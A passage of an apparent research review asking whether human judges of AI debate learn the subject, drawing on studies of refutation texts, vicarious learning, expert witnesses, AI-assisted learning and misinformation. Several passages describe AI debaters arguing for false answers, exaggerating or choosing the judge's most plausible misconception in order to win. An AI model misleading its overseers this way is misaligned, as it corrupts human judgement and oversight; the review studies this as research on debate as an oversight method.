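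People can also correct a mistake without understanding the subject any better. Danielson and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility. If this person treats that as an isolated fact, they may know no more about viruses or fertility than before. But correcting a mistake about how the greenhouse effect works may change how someone understands global warming as a whole. A judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment who learned only that quantum computers exist would be more like the person in the vaccine example.

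In three experiments in *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, people read a text refuting a misconception and later read another designed to bring that misconception back to mind. The misconception interfered less with their reading when the second text came soon after the first, but after a longer delay they could no longer transfer what they had learned. Similarly, a debate judge might do well on a new question immediately after reading the transcript, but a few weeks later do no better than before reading it.

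### Watching someone else being taught

Educational researchers call learning from other people's lessons vicarious learning. In *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively*, Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008) had pairs of students watch a recording of another student being tutored in physics. The pairs learned to solve the problems as well as students who had a tutor to themselves. But the pairs also worked on the same problems as the student in the recording and could discuss them with each other.

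A later experiment compared recordings of tutoring with recordings of lectures on diffusion, the process by which a drop of dye spreads through water. Diffusion is hard to understand because the dye seems to flow in one direction while its molecules move randomly. Many students think the molecules are trying to spread out evenly. Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017) describe the results in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* and analyse what the students said and did while they watched.

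Five tutors each taught two university students and recorded two lectures on the same material. Forty other students worked in pairs, with half watching the tutoring and half watching the lectures. All the pairs could pause the video and had a workbook with 22 questions to answer together. They took a multiple-choice test before and after, and the researchers focused on 11 transfer questions, which were about situations unlike those in the workbook.

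Students who watched tutoring improved on these questions by 1.08 standard deviations, about as much as the students who received it (1.07). Those who watched a lecture improved by 0.36, which was not statistically significant. Chi and colleagues report an effect size of 0.07 for the comparison between the two kinds of video, but their *t* statistic of 2.05, with 20 students in each group, corresponds to an effect of about 0.65.

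Even that result is fairly fragile. It only just reached statistical significance, and the calculation treats the 40 students as independent although they worked in 20 pairs. If one student understood diffusion and explained it to their partner, both scores partly reflect the first student's understanding. But other experiments, including the one with the physics videos, also found that students watching alone learned more from dialogues than from lectures, so the finding doesn't depend on this one small group.

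The tutors covered fewer of the relevant concepts when tutoring than when lecturing, an average of 10.9 compared with 14.5. The students being tutored raised another 3.6, which made the totals equal. So extra information doesn't explain why people who watched the tutoring learned more.

### When two computer characters disagree

The experiments closest to AI debate used animated computer characters. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2014), people discussed scientific reasoning with two of these characters, a tutor and a fellow student. Sometimes the characters agreed and were right, and at other times one or both were wrong. The learner then had to say whose opinion had more scientific merit, much as a judge does in a debate.

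For example, a learner might watch a tutor and a student discuss a study in which people took a new vitamin and had fewer colds that winter. The tutor says the study is convincing because hundreds of people took part. The student says it isn't, because nobody recorded how many colds similar people had without the vitamin. A learner who has never thought about comparison groups has to work out whether having hundreds of participants makes up for the lack of a comparison group.

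In two experiments, the contradictions helped only the learners they confused, who did substantially better on multiple-choice and transfer tests. Most learners didn't report feeling more confused after a contradiction, so the researchers inferred confusion from learners' answers immediately afterwards, treating trouble choosing the correct opinion as a sign of it.

People whose immediate answers suggested they were struggling could end up learning more than people who weren't. This is an unusual result for anyone who judges a debate by its verdicts, because researchers who stopped the experiment after the verdict would count the struggle only as a failure.

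However, the researchers randomly assigned who heard contradictions, but not who became confused. People who became confused may have known less at the start, and so had more to learn, or they may have been paying closer attention. The result is therefore weaker evidence that confusion causes learning than a comparison between people who did and didn't hear contradictions would be.

Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, stresses that confusion only gives learners an opportunity to learn, and that they have to make the effort to resolve it, for example by reflecting on the problem. In the vitamin example, learners who get stuck have learned something if they then work out why a comparison group is necessary, but probably very little if they just side with the tutor because tutors are usually right.

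It may also matter that one character was a tutor. Lehman and Graesser (2014) point out in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning* that researchers have paid less attention to who is contradicting whom than to the contradictions themselves. In their experiment, two student characters disagreed about flaws in studies. This is closer to AI debate, where neither debater has a higher status that the judge could use as a clue.

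### How a disagreement might lead to learning

Researchers have proposed several ways a disagreement could teach someone who isn't taking part, and together these suggest a sequence in which learning might happen. Suppose a judge believes any drug that shrinks tumours must help patients live longer, and reads a debate about a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer.

1. The judge notices a conflict. One debater says that the drug works because tumours shrank, and the other says that patients died just as soon. D'Mello and Graesser (2014) list contradictions among the events that put people in a state of "cognitive disequilibrium", in which what they have just encountered doesn't fit what they expected.
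2. The old belief and the new explanation are in the judge's mind at the same time. This happens because the debater names the belief and then says what is wrong with it, for example that the tumours grew back within months.
3. The judge works out how the facts fit together. They might realise that a scan after six weeks can show a smaller tumour without showing what happens later.
4. The new explanation comes to mind the next time the subject comes up. A judge who hears about another drug now asks how long the patients lived.

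Danielson and colleagues think their results best support the Knowledge Revision Components framework, a theory about the second step. According to this theory, people don't erase an old belief when they learn something new. The old and new beliefs compete, and people use whichever comes to mind more easily. A refutation helps because it brings both to mind in quick succession, so the reader can compare them, and because a good causal explanation connects the correct idea to more of what the reader knows. The evidence is indirect. The researchers favour the theory partly because refutations worked about equally well in many circumstances, which suggests a basic mechanism such as working memory.

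Chi and colleagues put more weight on the third step. They divide what learners do into four kinds of activity, in order of how much they expect people to learn:

| Activity | What the learner does | What a debate judge might do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pays attention | Reads the transcript |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Highlights a quotation or copies it out |
| Constructive | Produces something that wasn't in the material | Explains in their own words why an argument fails |
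| Interactive | Builds on another person's ideas, and has theirs built on | Discusses the argument with another judge |

In the diffusion experiment, students who watched tutoring did more of the activities in the lower half of this table. They made about 45 relevant comments each, compared with 28 for students who watched lectures. They worked out an average of 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest, while students who watched lectures worked out 10.9. Pairs whose members made more relevant comments tended to learn more (*r* = 0.50).

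Muller and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the benefit of dialogues: people learn from hearing the mistake and the correction. Chi and colleagues reject it because neither the number of mistakes in a recording nor the amount of feedback from the tutor had a significant correlation with how much viewers learned. They think the mistakes instead motivate viewers to try harder. After a student in the video said something wrong, for instance, the average number of relevant comments from the pair watching rose from 2.9 to 3.7.

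But the correlations are very weak evidence against Muller's explanation, because there were only ten pairs. The correlation between mistakes and learning was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. People learned about as much from the single-speaker refutation as from the dialogue. That result is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on watching another student, because the refutation had no student to watch. Both explanations could be partly right. A correction might supply the idea a viewer needs, while another student's struggle encourages the viewer to think about it.

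The students watching the diffusion videos also referred more often to what the person being tutored had said (8.7 times on average) than to what the tutor had said (4.0 times). Chi and colleagues suggest that beginners find another beginner easier to follow, and that they copy what that person does to learn, such as asking questions. An AI debate usually doesn't include a beginner, because both debaters are supposed to be experts and neither is trying to learn.

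### Opposing experts in court

Jurors regularly have to judge arguments between experts on subjects they have never studied. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of court. It also relied on cross-examination and opposing evidence to expose weak testimony that judges let in. This approach assumes that jurors become better at telling good science from bad when one expert criticises another.

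Psychologists call this sensitisation. The alternative is general scepticism, in which jurors conclude that experts can find a study to support anything and trust all of them less. To tell these apart, researchers need to vary the quality of the first expert's evidence. The following numbers are invented to show how the results would differ:

| | Jurors who trust a sound study | Jurors who trust a flawed study | Correct on average |
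|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Opposing expert causes sensitisation | 60% | 35% | 62.5% |
| Opposing expert causes general scepticism | 45% | 45% | 50% |

The last column assumes that half of the studies are sound, and that a juror is correct to trust a sound study or distrust a flawed one. In the general scepticism row, the opposing expert has changed many jurors' minds without making them any better at judging evidence. An experiment that included only the flawed study would find that trust fell from 60% to 45%, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the jurors had learned to spot the flaw.

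*The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) reports an experiment in which mock jurors read a trial transcript. The defence expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods. Opposing testimony made jurors more likely to vote guilty, but it didn't make them more sensitive to flaws in the defence expert's research. Instead, they became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the prosecution's expert had directly addressed the defence expert's methods.

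This result is discouraging for the claim that debate teaches. The expert who addressed the methods did roughly what an honest debater should do, but the jurors didn't learn to tell sound research from flawed research. However, the experts couldn't keep replying to each other until they had narrowed the dispute to one small claim, as debaters can in some AI protocols. The verdict is also only an indirect measure of what the jurors thought of the science, because a written trial gives them other reasons to convict or acquit.

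General scepticism would look different in an AI debate, because a juror can ignore both experts and decide the case on other evidence, while a debate judge has to choose one of the debaters' answers. A judge who distrusted both would probably keep their original answer or report a confidence close to 50%. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, debates changed fewer judgements than consultancies did, and general scepticism might be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because judges' accuracy rose by 7 points after the debates, and distrusting both sides equally wouldn't help them choose the right one.

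Other research gives more reason to think jurors can understand technical evidence. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) showed 480 people from a jury pool a video of a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA from their mothers, so a match between a hair and a suspect can't rule out the suspect's brothers or sisters. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well overall, although some got definitions wrong or drew the wrong conclusions. Those with more education or more courses in mathematics and science understood it better.

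The study shows that many ordinary people can follow contested scientific evidence well enough to answer questions about it. The researchers didn't compare the trial with a version that had only one expert, so we can't tell whether the jurors learned from the disagreement. They might have understood as much, or more, from a clear lecture about mitochondrial DNA.

### What changes when the speakers want to win

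Suppose two AI debaters argue about the forces on the juggling ball after it leaves the hand. One says that gravity is the only force. The other says that the hand's upward force stays with the ball and gradually fades. Each states the other's view, calls it a common misconception and offers an explanation. The transcript then contains two refutations, one of which argues against the correct view.

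A physics student watching Muller's dialogue can rely on the tutor being right, but a debate judge doesn't know which debater is honest and may never find out. The animated characters in D'Mello's experiments contradicted each other, but they corrected their misleading statements before the end. In a debate, the dishonest side has no reason to admit its mistake, and the transcript may end with both sides still insisting they are right.

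What a judge learns may therefore depend on the verdict. Let *p* be the probability that the judge sides with the honest debater, *G* the judge's average gain on a test when that happens and *L* the average loss when it doesn't. The overall gain is then

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose for illustration that judges gain 10 points of understanding when they pick the right answer and lose 10 when they pick the wrong one. If they are right 84% of the time, as they were in Michael and colleagues' debates between people, they gain 6.8 points on average. If they are right 57.6% of the time, as they were after Carro and colleagues' AI debates, they gain only about 1.5. The true gain and loss are unknown, and a wrong answer could bring a smaller loss or even a gain, since the judge might still learn useful facts. How often debates leave people with lasting false beliefs is a separate problem. But a teaching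 method that works when people know whom to trust could work much less well when they have to guess.

Competition can lead debaters to raise and correct mistakes that the judge already makes. A dishonest debater that wants to win has a reason to look for the wrong idea that the judge will find most plausible, and this will often be one of those mistakes. The honest debater then has a reason to explain exactly what is wrong with it. A teacher would have to work to find such mistakes. Muller and colleagues, for example, used decades of research on students' mistakes to decide which ones to include.

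Three physics teachers, each with more than 30 years of experience, checked the scripts of the Sydney videos, and the team made sure that all four videos contained the same correct physics. A debater, by contrast, will leave out a correct explanation if a shorter argument wins. If the judge can settle the question about the forces on a juggled ball because one debater contradicted itself, the judge may never hear why gravity is the only force on the ball.

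How much carries over to debate judges also depends on which explanation of the classroom results is correct. If people learn because someone names their mistake and refutes it, a debate can do that, as long as the judge believes the right refutation. If they learn by watching a beginner struggle, two fluent experts are a poor substitute. If they learn by working to resolve their own confusion, the benefit depends on what the judge does while reading. Having to give a verdict is a reason to think harder, but only until the judge feels confident enough to choose. The students in the diffusion experiment, by contrast, had 22 questions to answer and a partner to discuss them with.

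The difference in length may matter just as much. At a normal speaking speed of 150 words a minute, the 11-minute dialogue about Newton's laws would be about 1,700 words, while the transcripts in Carro and colleagues' experiment had about 600. The Sydney videos also had diagrams, animations and demonstrations, and they covered only two laws with three everyday examples.

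## Do people learn from AI help, or only rely on it?

People often do better work with AI help, but do no better than before once the help is gone. Whether they learn depends partly on how much of the thinking they still have to do. In experiments on everyday decisions, people learned when they had to work out the answer from an explanation, or when the explanation addressed a mistake they were likely to make. They learned much less when the system recommended an answer and gave reasons for it.

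We might expect judges to learn something from a debate because they make the decision themselves. But none of these experiments involved judging a debate, and debates differ from the successful designs in ways that could affect how much judges learn.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether getting a recommendation from an AI system, as well as relevant information, affects incidental learning, which is learning that happens as a by-product of doing something else. Suppose someone has to say which of two lunches contains more fat, and the system tells them that avocados are a significant source of fat. They have to look for the avocado themselves unless the system also recommends the lunch that contains it, in which case they can just follow the recommendation.

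The experiments covered eight nutritional facts, with three questions about each, and every question compared a different pair of meals. The first question measured what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned. For some facts, the help came from a simulated AI system. For others, participants had no AI, but after answering they were told whether they were right and, in some cases, the relevant fact.

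The researchers tried three kinds of AI help, each in a separate experiment. They measured the change in each person's score as a share of the largest possible rise or, if the score fell, of the largest possible fall. With this measure, one person's fall can't cancel out many people's improvements, as it can with normalised gain.

| AI help | Participants | Improvement while the AI helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" only | Learning from the fact, given afterwards |
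|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than being told whether their answers were right or wrong. A repeat of that experiment with new participants produced the same result.

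Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation. In one earlier study, people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but those without arrows learned more.

The comparison between the three kinds of help is weaker than it looks in the table, because no experiment included more than one of them. The screen also had green arrows, which pointed to the recommended answer when there was one and to the explanation otherwise, so they might have drawn more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. The test came soon afterwards, since paid participants typically finished the whole experiment in six minutes. It mostly measured whether people remembered a fact and could apply it to another meal, which requires much less than understanding how a cancer drug works.

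The researchers had expected people to learn when they answered first and then saw the AI's advice. People corrected many of their answers but showed no sign of learning. They may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without connecting the explanation to what they knew. So a corrected verdict after a debate, which some of Carro and colleagues' judges gave, may also be poor evidence of learning.

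### Explaining why the likely mistake is wrong

People can also learn from a system that does make a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for her. In a contrastive explanation, people read that many would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

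To write these explanations, the researchers needed to predict the mistake. They built the system in four parts:

1. One model, based on an exercise expert's choices, scored the exercises for each character.
2. Another model, based on laypeople's unaided choices, predicted which wrong answer people would find most tempting.
3. The software identified how the two exercises differed, for example in how much they improve flexibility.
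4. GPT-4 turned the differences into a short explanation.

The experiment included 628 people. Each made five decisions alone, then 14 with help (or without, in the control group), then five more alone. By design, the simulated AI gave a wrong recommendation in four of the 14. The scores for the final five are adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help during the 14 decisions | Right answers afterwards, without help | Wrong recommendations followed |
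|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted mistake later scored 8 percentage points higher on a five-question test than those who saw ordinary explanations, a difference of less than half a question. The effect was 0.35 standard deviations, close to the average for refutation texts (0.37), which work in a similar way.

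Ordinary explanations probably taught people something too. Their advantage over no help was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the estimate was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.57. The comparisons with the control group may slightly favour the AI, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the control group. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

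These results partly conflict with those of the nutrition experiments. Every explanation in those experiments was in effect contrastive, because with only two meals, a reason to choose one is a reason not to choose the other. Yet people who also saw a recommendation learned little. Practice may be one reason for the difference. The exercise experiment returned to the same few principles 14 times, while the nutrition experiments explained each fact only once.

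Learning didn't protect people from bad advice. In every group that had AI help, people followed more than half of the wrong recommendations. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people deciding alone. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in these cases the contrastive explanation compared two wrong options. In a debate, one of the two answers is normally right.

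People's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they learned. This directly supports the earlier warning that a trial of debate shouldn't rely on judges' ratings of their own understanding.

Both research teams also found that some people benefited more than others. People who were willing to consider opposing views learned more from contrastive explanations, scoring 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for people who were less willing. In the nutrition experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than others from an explanation without a recommendation (0.39 compared with 0.26). If the same is true of debates, judges could improve on average even if many of them learn almost nothing.

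### Better practice, worse results alone

AI help can also leave people worse off than no help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Some used a version of GPT-4 similar to ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers, and a control group practised without AI.

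The ordinary version raised students' practice grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. These are relative increases, so if the control group had scored 30 out of 100, the other two groups would have scored about 44 and 68. But when the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had access. The researchers said these students had used the AI as a crutch.

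The tutoring version largely prevented this harm. But although its users improved hugely during practice, they did only about as well afterwards as the control group, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Judged by practice grades alone, both versions would have seemed excellent for learning, and verdict accuracy can mislead in the same way as a measure of what debate judges learn.

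Students also overestimated how well they were learning, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports.

Another mathematics experiment had a better result, showing that AI-written material can teach the subject. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors and no hints, with 274 participants. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without hints. The gains from ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints did not differ significantly.

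These experiments used models that are now old, but a more capable model wouldn't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 reasons much better than its predecessor.

### Developers learning a new library

Adults with a good reason to understand their work can also learn less with AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 regular Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

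The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations). With only 26 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the loss could be small or very large. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The group without AI did better on the quiz even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

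The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This resembles D'Mello's finding that confusion can help people who work through it.

The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
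|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%. People who had the assistant write code could therefore still do well if they also asked it for explanations. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The highest average comes from only two people.

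In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objected that participants had no incentive to teach themselves Trio. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so many may not have cared about the quiz. This is a fair criticism of the study as a guide to how developers learn at work, but it makes the study more relevant to debate, where a judge's job is to reach a verdict. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule also deducted points for every extra round.

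The pilot studies show that it can be hard to keep participants from using AI in an unaided test. On one recruitment website, 35% of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to change websites and check screen recordings. Carro and colleagues also recruited judges online and told them not to look anything up, but an instruction alone may not be enough.

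### Failing to learn and losing a skill

The developers failed to gain a skill, rather than losing one they already had. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which accountants did lose skills. The accountants had relied on software for years to manage a company's fixed assets, and the decline in their skills became obvious when the company discontinued the software.

People can also gain abilities that last only as long as the help does. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which AI let non-technical consultants do data science. The study's researchers called this an "exoskeleton" because the consultants could no longer do the work without the AI.

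These studies don't establish that AI is eroding people's skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* argues that nobody has the data to tell. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' records of how people use AI cover huge numbers of people, but don't measure what those people could do without it.

The distinction matters for debate because judges could be novices or experts. A novice who reads debates might fail to learn a subject that they would have learned by studying the evidence directly. An expert who judges debates for years and stops checking evidence might lose the ability to check it. In experiments so far, each judge has spent only minutes or hours on any one question, so the experiments couldn't have detected this loss of skill.

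### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

If AI systems know things that no person knows, learning those things from them may be much harder than learning facts about avocados. The best evidence that people can do it comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from it, including some that seemed to go beyond what people knew.

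The researchers then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. This is a much stronger result than people learning school mathematics from ChatGPT, because the students were already among the best players in the world and the teaching material came from a system that was better than them.

The grandmasters had to find good moves themselves, in positions that researchers had chosen to illustrate an idea, whereas the novice only counts the score at the end of AlphaZero's game of Go.

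But the four grandmasters already knew an enormous amount about chess, and most people would probably learn little from the same positions. The researchers, rather than AlphaZero, also chose what to teach and how to illustrate it, whereas a debater chooses its own arguments and chooses them to win. Chess may also be unusually easy to learn from an AI. Gajos and Mamykina mention earlier research in which people learned from an AI's chess recommendations when the explanations were good enough, but suggest that this may not apply to other tasks because chess players tend to think hard about the game anyway.

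### Is judging a debate like the conditions in which people learned?

A debate judge also can't just accept the AI's answer, because the two debaters give different ones. If people learn more when they have to decide for themselves, judges should learn more from a debate than from a system that recommends one answer and explains it.

But the nutrition experiment withheld recommendations more completely than a debate does. People in the experiment read a fact and had to work out which answer it supported, whereas each side in a debate recommends an answer and says why its facts support it. For the drug that blocks a repair enzyme, a bare explanation might say that tumours of this type have already lost their other means of repair, and leave the judge to work out what happens when the drug blocks the remaining one. A debater will usually add that the tumour dies and the drug therefore works.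 The judge can then choose between two finished arguments without doing any of the reasoning.

A debate may also work like a contrastive explanation if the honest debater's rebuttal addresses a mistake that the judge is likely to make. In the exercise experiment, people learned somewhat more when the explanation addressed a likely mistake than when it addressed a random alternative (47% compared with 41%), though the difference was only marginally significant. Judges may therefore learn less from a debate if the experimenters choose a wrong answer that no judge would have considered than if they choose a common misconception.

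Buçinca and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a future design very close to debate, in which one AI agent argues for the answer people would probably choose and another argues for the AI's answer. They cite a fact-checking study in which people who saw reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false became less likely to follow a language model's mistakes. This is evidence that two-sided arguments can reduce reliance on a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that people knew more about the subject afterwards.

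People can learn from an AI even when some of its explanations are false. The exercise AI argued for a wrong answer in four of 14 decisions, and people still improved. The nutrition experiments didn't test whether people learn from an explanation they have reason to doubt, because the AI was always right. False explanations are more common in a debate with assigned answers, where one of the two debaters always argues for a wrong answer.

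The amount of practice may be a bigger difference. People in the exercise experiment made 14 decisions that depended on the same principles, and on average they answered about 0.75 more questions correctly, out of five, than people who had no help. Most of Carro and colleagues' judges had only one debate and one question afterwards. Even if each debate taught as much as one of those 14 decisions, the effect would very probably be too small to detect with a single question.

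## Can a debate leave the judge with false beliefs or false confidence?

A debate can probably leave its judge with false beliefs or false confidence, although nobody has measured how often. When experimenters assign two debaters opposing answers, one debater has to argue for a false answer, so part of what the judge reads may be untrue or chosen to mislead. Psychologists have studied what happens when people read false claims and then see a correction, mostly using news stories, trivia and health claims. A debate differs from those studies because it includes an opponent who can win by exposing the falsehood.

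In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers, so they don't have to lie. But the judge may still read falsehoods until training has made both debaters honest.

### Four outcomes for the judge

Suppose the drug that blocks a repair enzyme really does help patients live longer, and two debaters argue about whether it does. The judge could finish in any of these positions:

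| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right verdict for right reasons | The judge decides that the drug works because the tumour has lost its other means of repair. |
| Right verdict for wrong reasons | The judge decides that the drug works because a debater falsely said that it trains the immune system to attack tumours. |
| Wrong verdict, true facts learned | The judge decides that the drug doesn't work, but has correctly learned that it causes anaemia. |
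| Wrong verdict, false facts learned | The judge decides that the drug doesn't work because a debater falsely said that tumours break it down within minutes. |

The false claim about the immune system could come from the debater with the right answer. Debaters earn their reward by winning, so that debater also has a reason to exaggerate.

Verdict accuracy doesn't show how many judges have learned something false about the drug. Suppose that out of 100 judges, 40 are right for the right reasons, 25 are right but relied on false beliefs about how the drug acts, 15 are wrong but have learned only true facts about how it acts, and 20 are wrong and have learned false ones. Accuracy is 65%, but 45 judges now believe something false about how the drug acts, including 25 who gave the correct verdict.

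### False claims that survive a correction

People often continue to rely on a false claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one corrected this. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many people still mentioned the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that a correction usually makes people rely on the false claim less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect can occur even when people remember the correction or were warned about it beforehand.

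One explanation is that the correction leaves part of the event unexplained. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how people build a chain of causes to make sense of an event. If a correction removes one cause without supplying another, they may go back to the false one. For example, a dishonest debater might say that the drug causes anaemia by destroying red blood cells, and the opponent might reply only that no trial has found this. A judge who accepts the reply still doesn't know why patients become anaemic, and a month later might give the false explanation.

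Researchers disagree about how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected misinformation still had an effect, but a very small one on average (a correlation of −0.05). But a later meta-analysis of misinformation about science seemed to show that corrections hardly work, with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero.

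Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), and Simmons, in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), objected that this average combined two different things. The meta-analysis counted how far people had corrected their beliefs as a positive number and how much of the false belief remained as a negative one. If a correction removes half of a false belief, the two cancel out and the correction seems to have failed. Chan and Albarracin, who did the meta-analysis, defended the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) as a comparison of how much corrections achieve with how much they leave undone. But they agreed that corrections work, and put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39 standard deviations. Simmons warned against relying on any of these averages because the studies differ so much. Still,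 both sides accept that people usually correct a false belief about science only partly.

A false claim doesn't always keep influencing people after it is retracted. In *Did he or didn't he?*, researchers gave people a damaging false claim about a person and then retracted it. One of three experiments showed a small continued influence on what people thought of the person, and the other two showed none.

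### Repetition makes claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, people rated statements they had already seen as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

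Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition raises a statement's perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs of publication bias. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions. Knowing about the subject doesn't fully protect people from this effect. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, repeated claims seemed truer even to people who disagreed with their message.

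A debater with three turns can make the same false claim three times, and an opponent who quotes the claim to refute it repeats it again. However, judges read differently from most people in these experiments, because they are trying to decide who is right. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of only 0.10 standard deviations when people had to judge whether statements were true on first reading them, compared with 0.47 when people just read them. Debate judges should therefore be partly protected.

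The protection may not last. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it disappeared after about two days, and Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found an illusory truth effect after a month. A judge who dismisses a claim during the debate might therefore find it plausible a few days later, and a test given right after the debate would not detect this.

### Feeling that you understand

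Judges can also believe only true things and still overrate how well they understand them. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. People learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
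3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this illusion of understanding again in three studies with 607 people.

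One reason may be that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. A judge who has read that the drug "stops tumours repairing their DNA" knows what the drug does. They may not realise they can't explain why unrepaired DNA kills a cell until someone asks them to.

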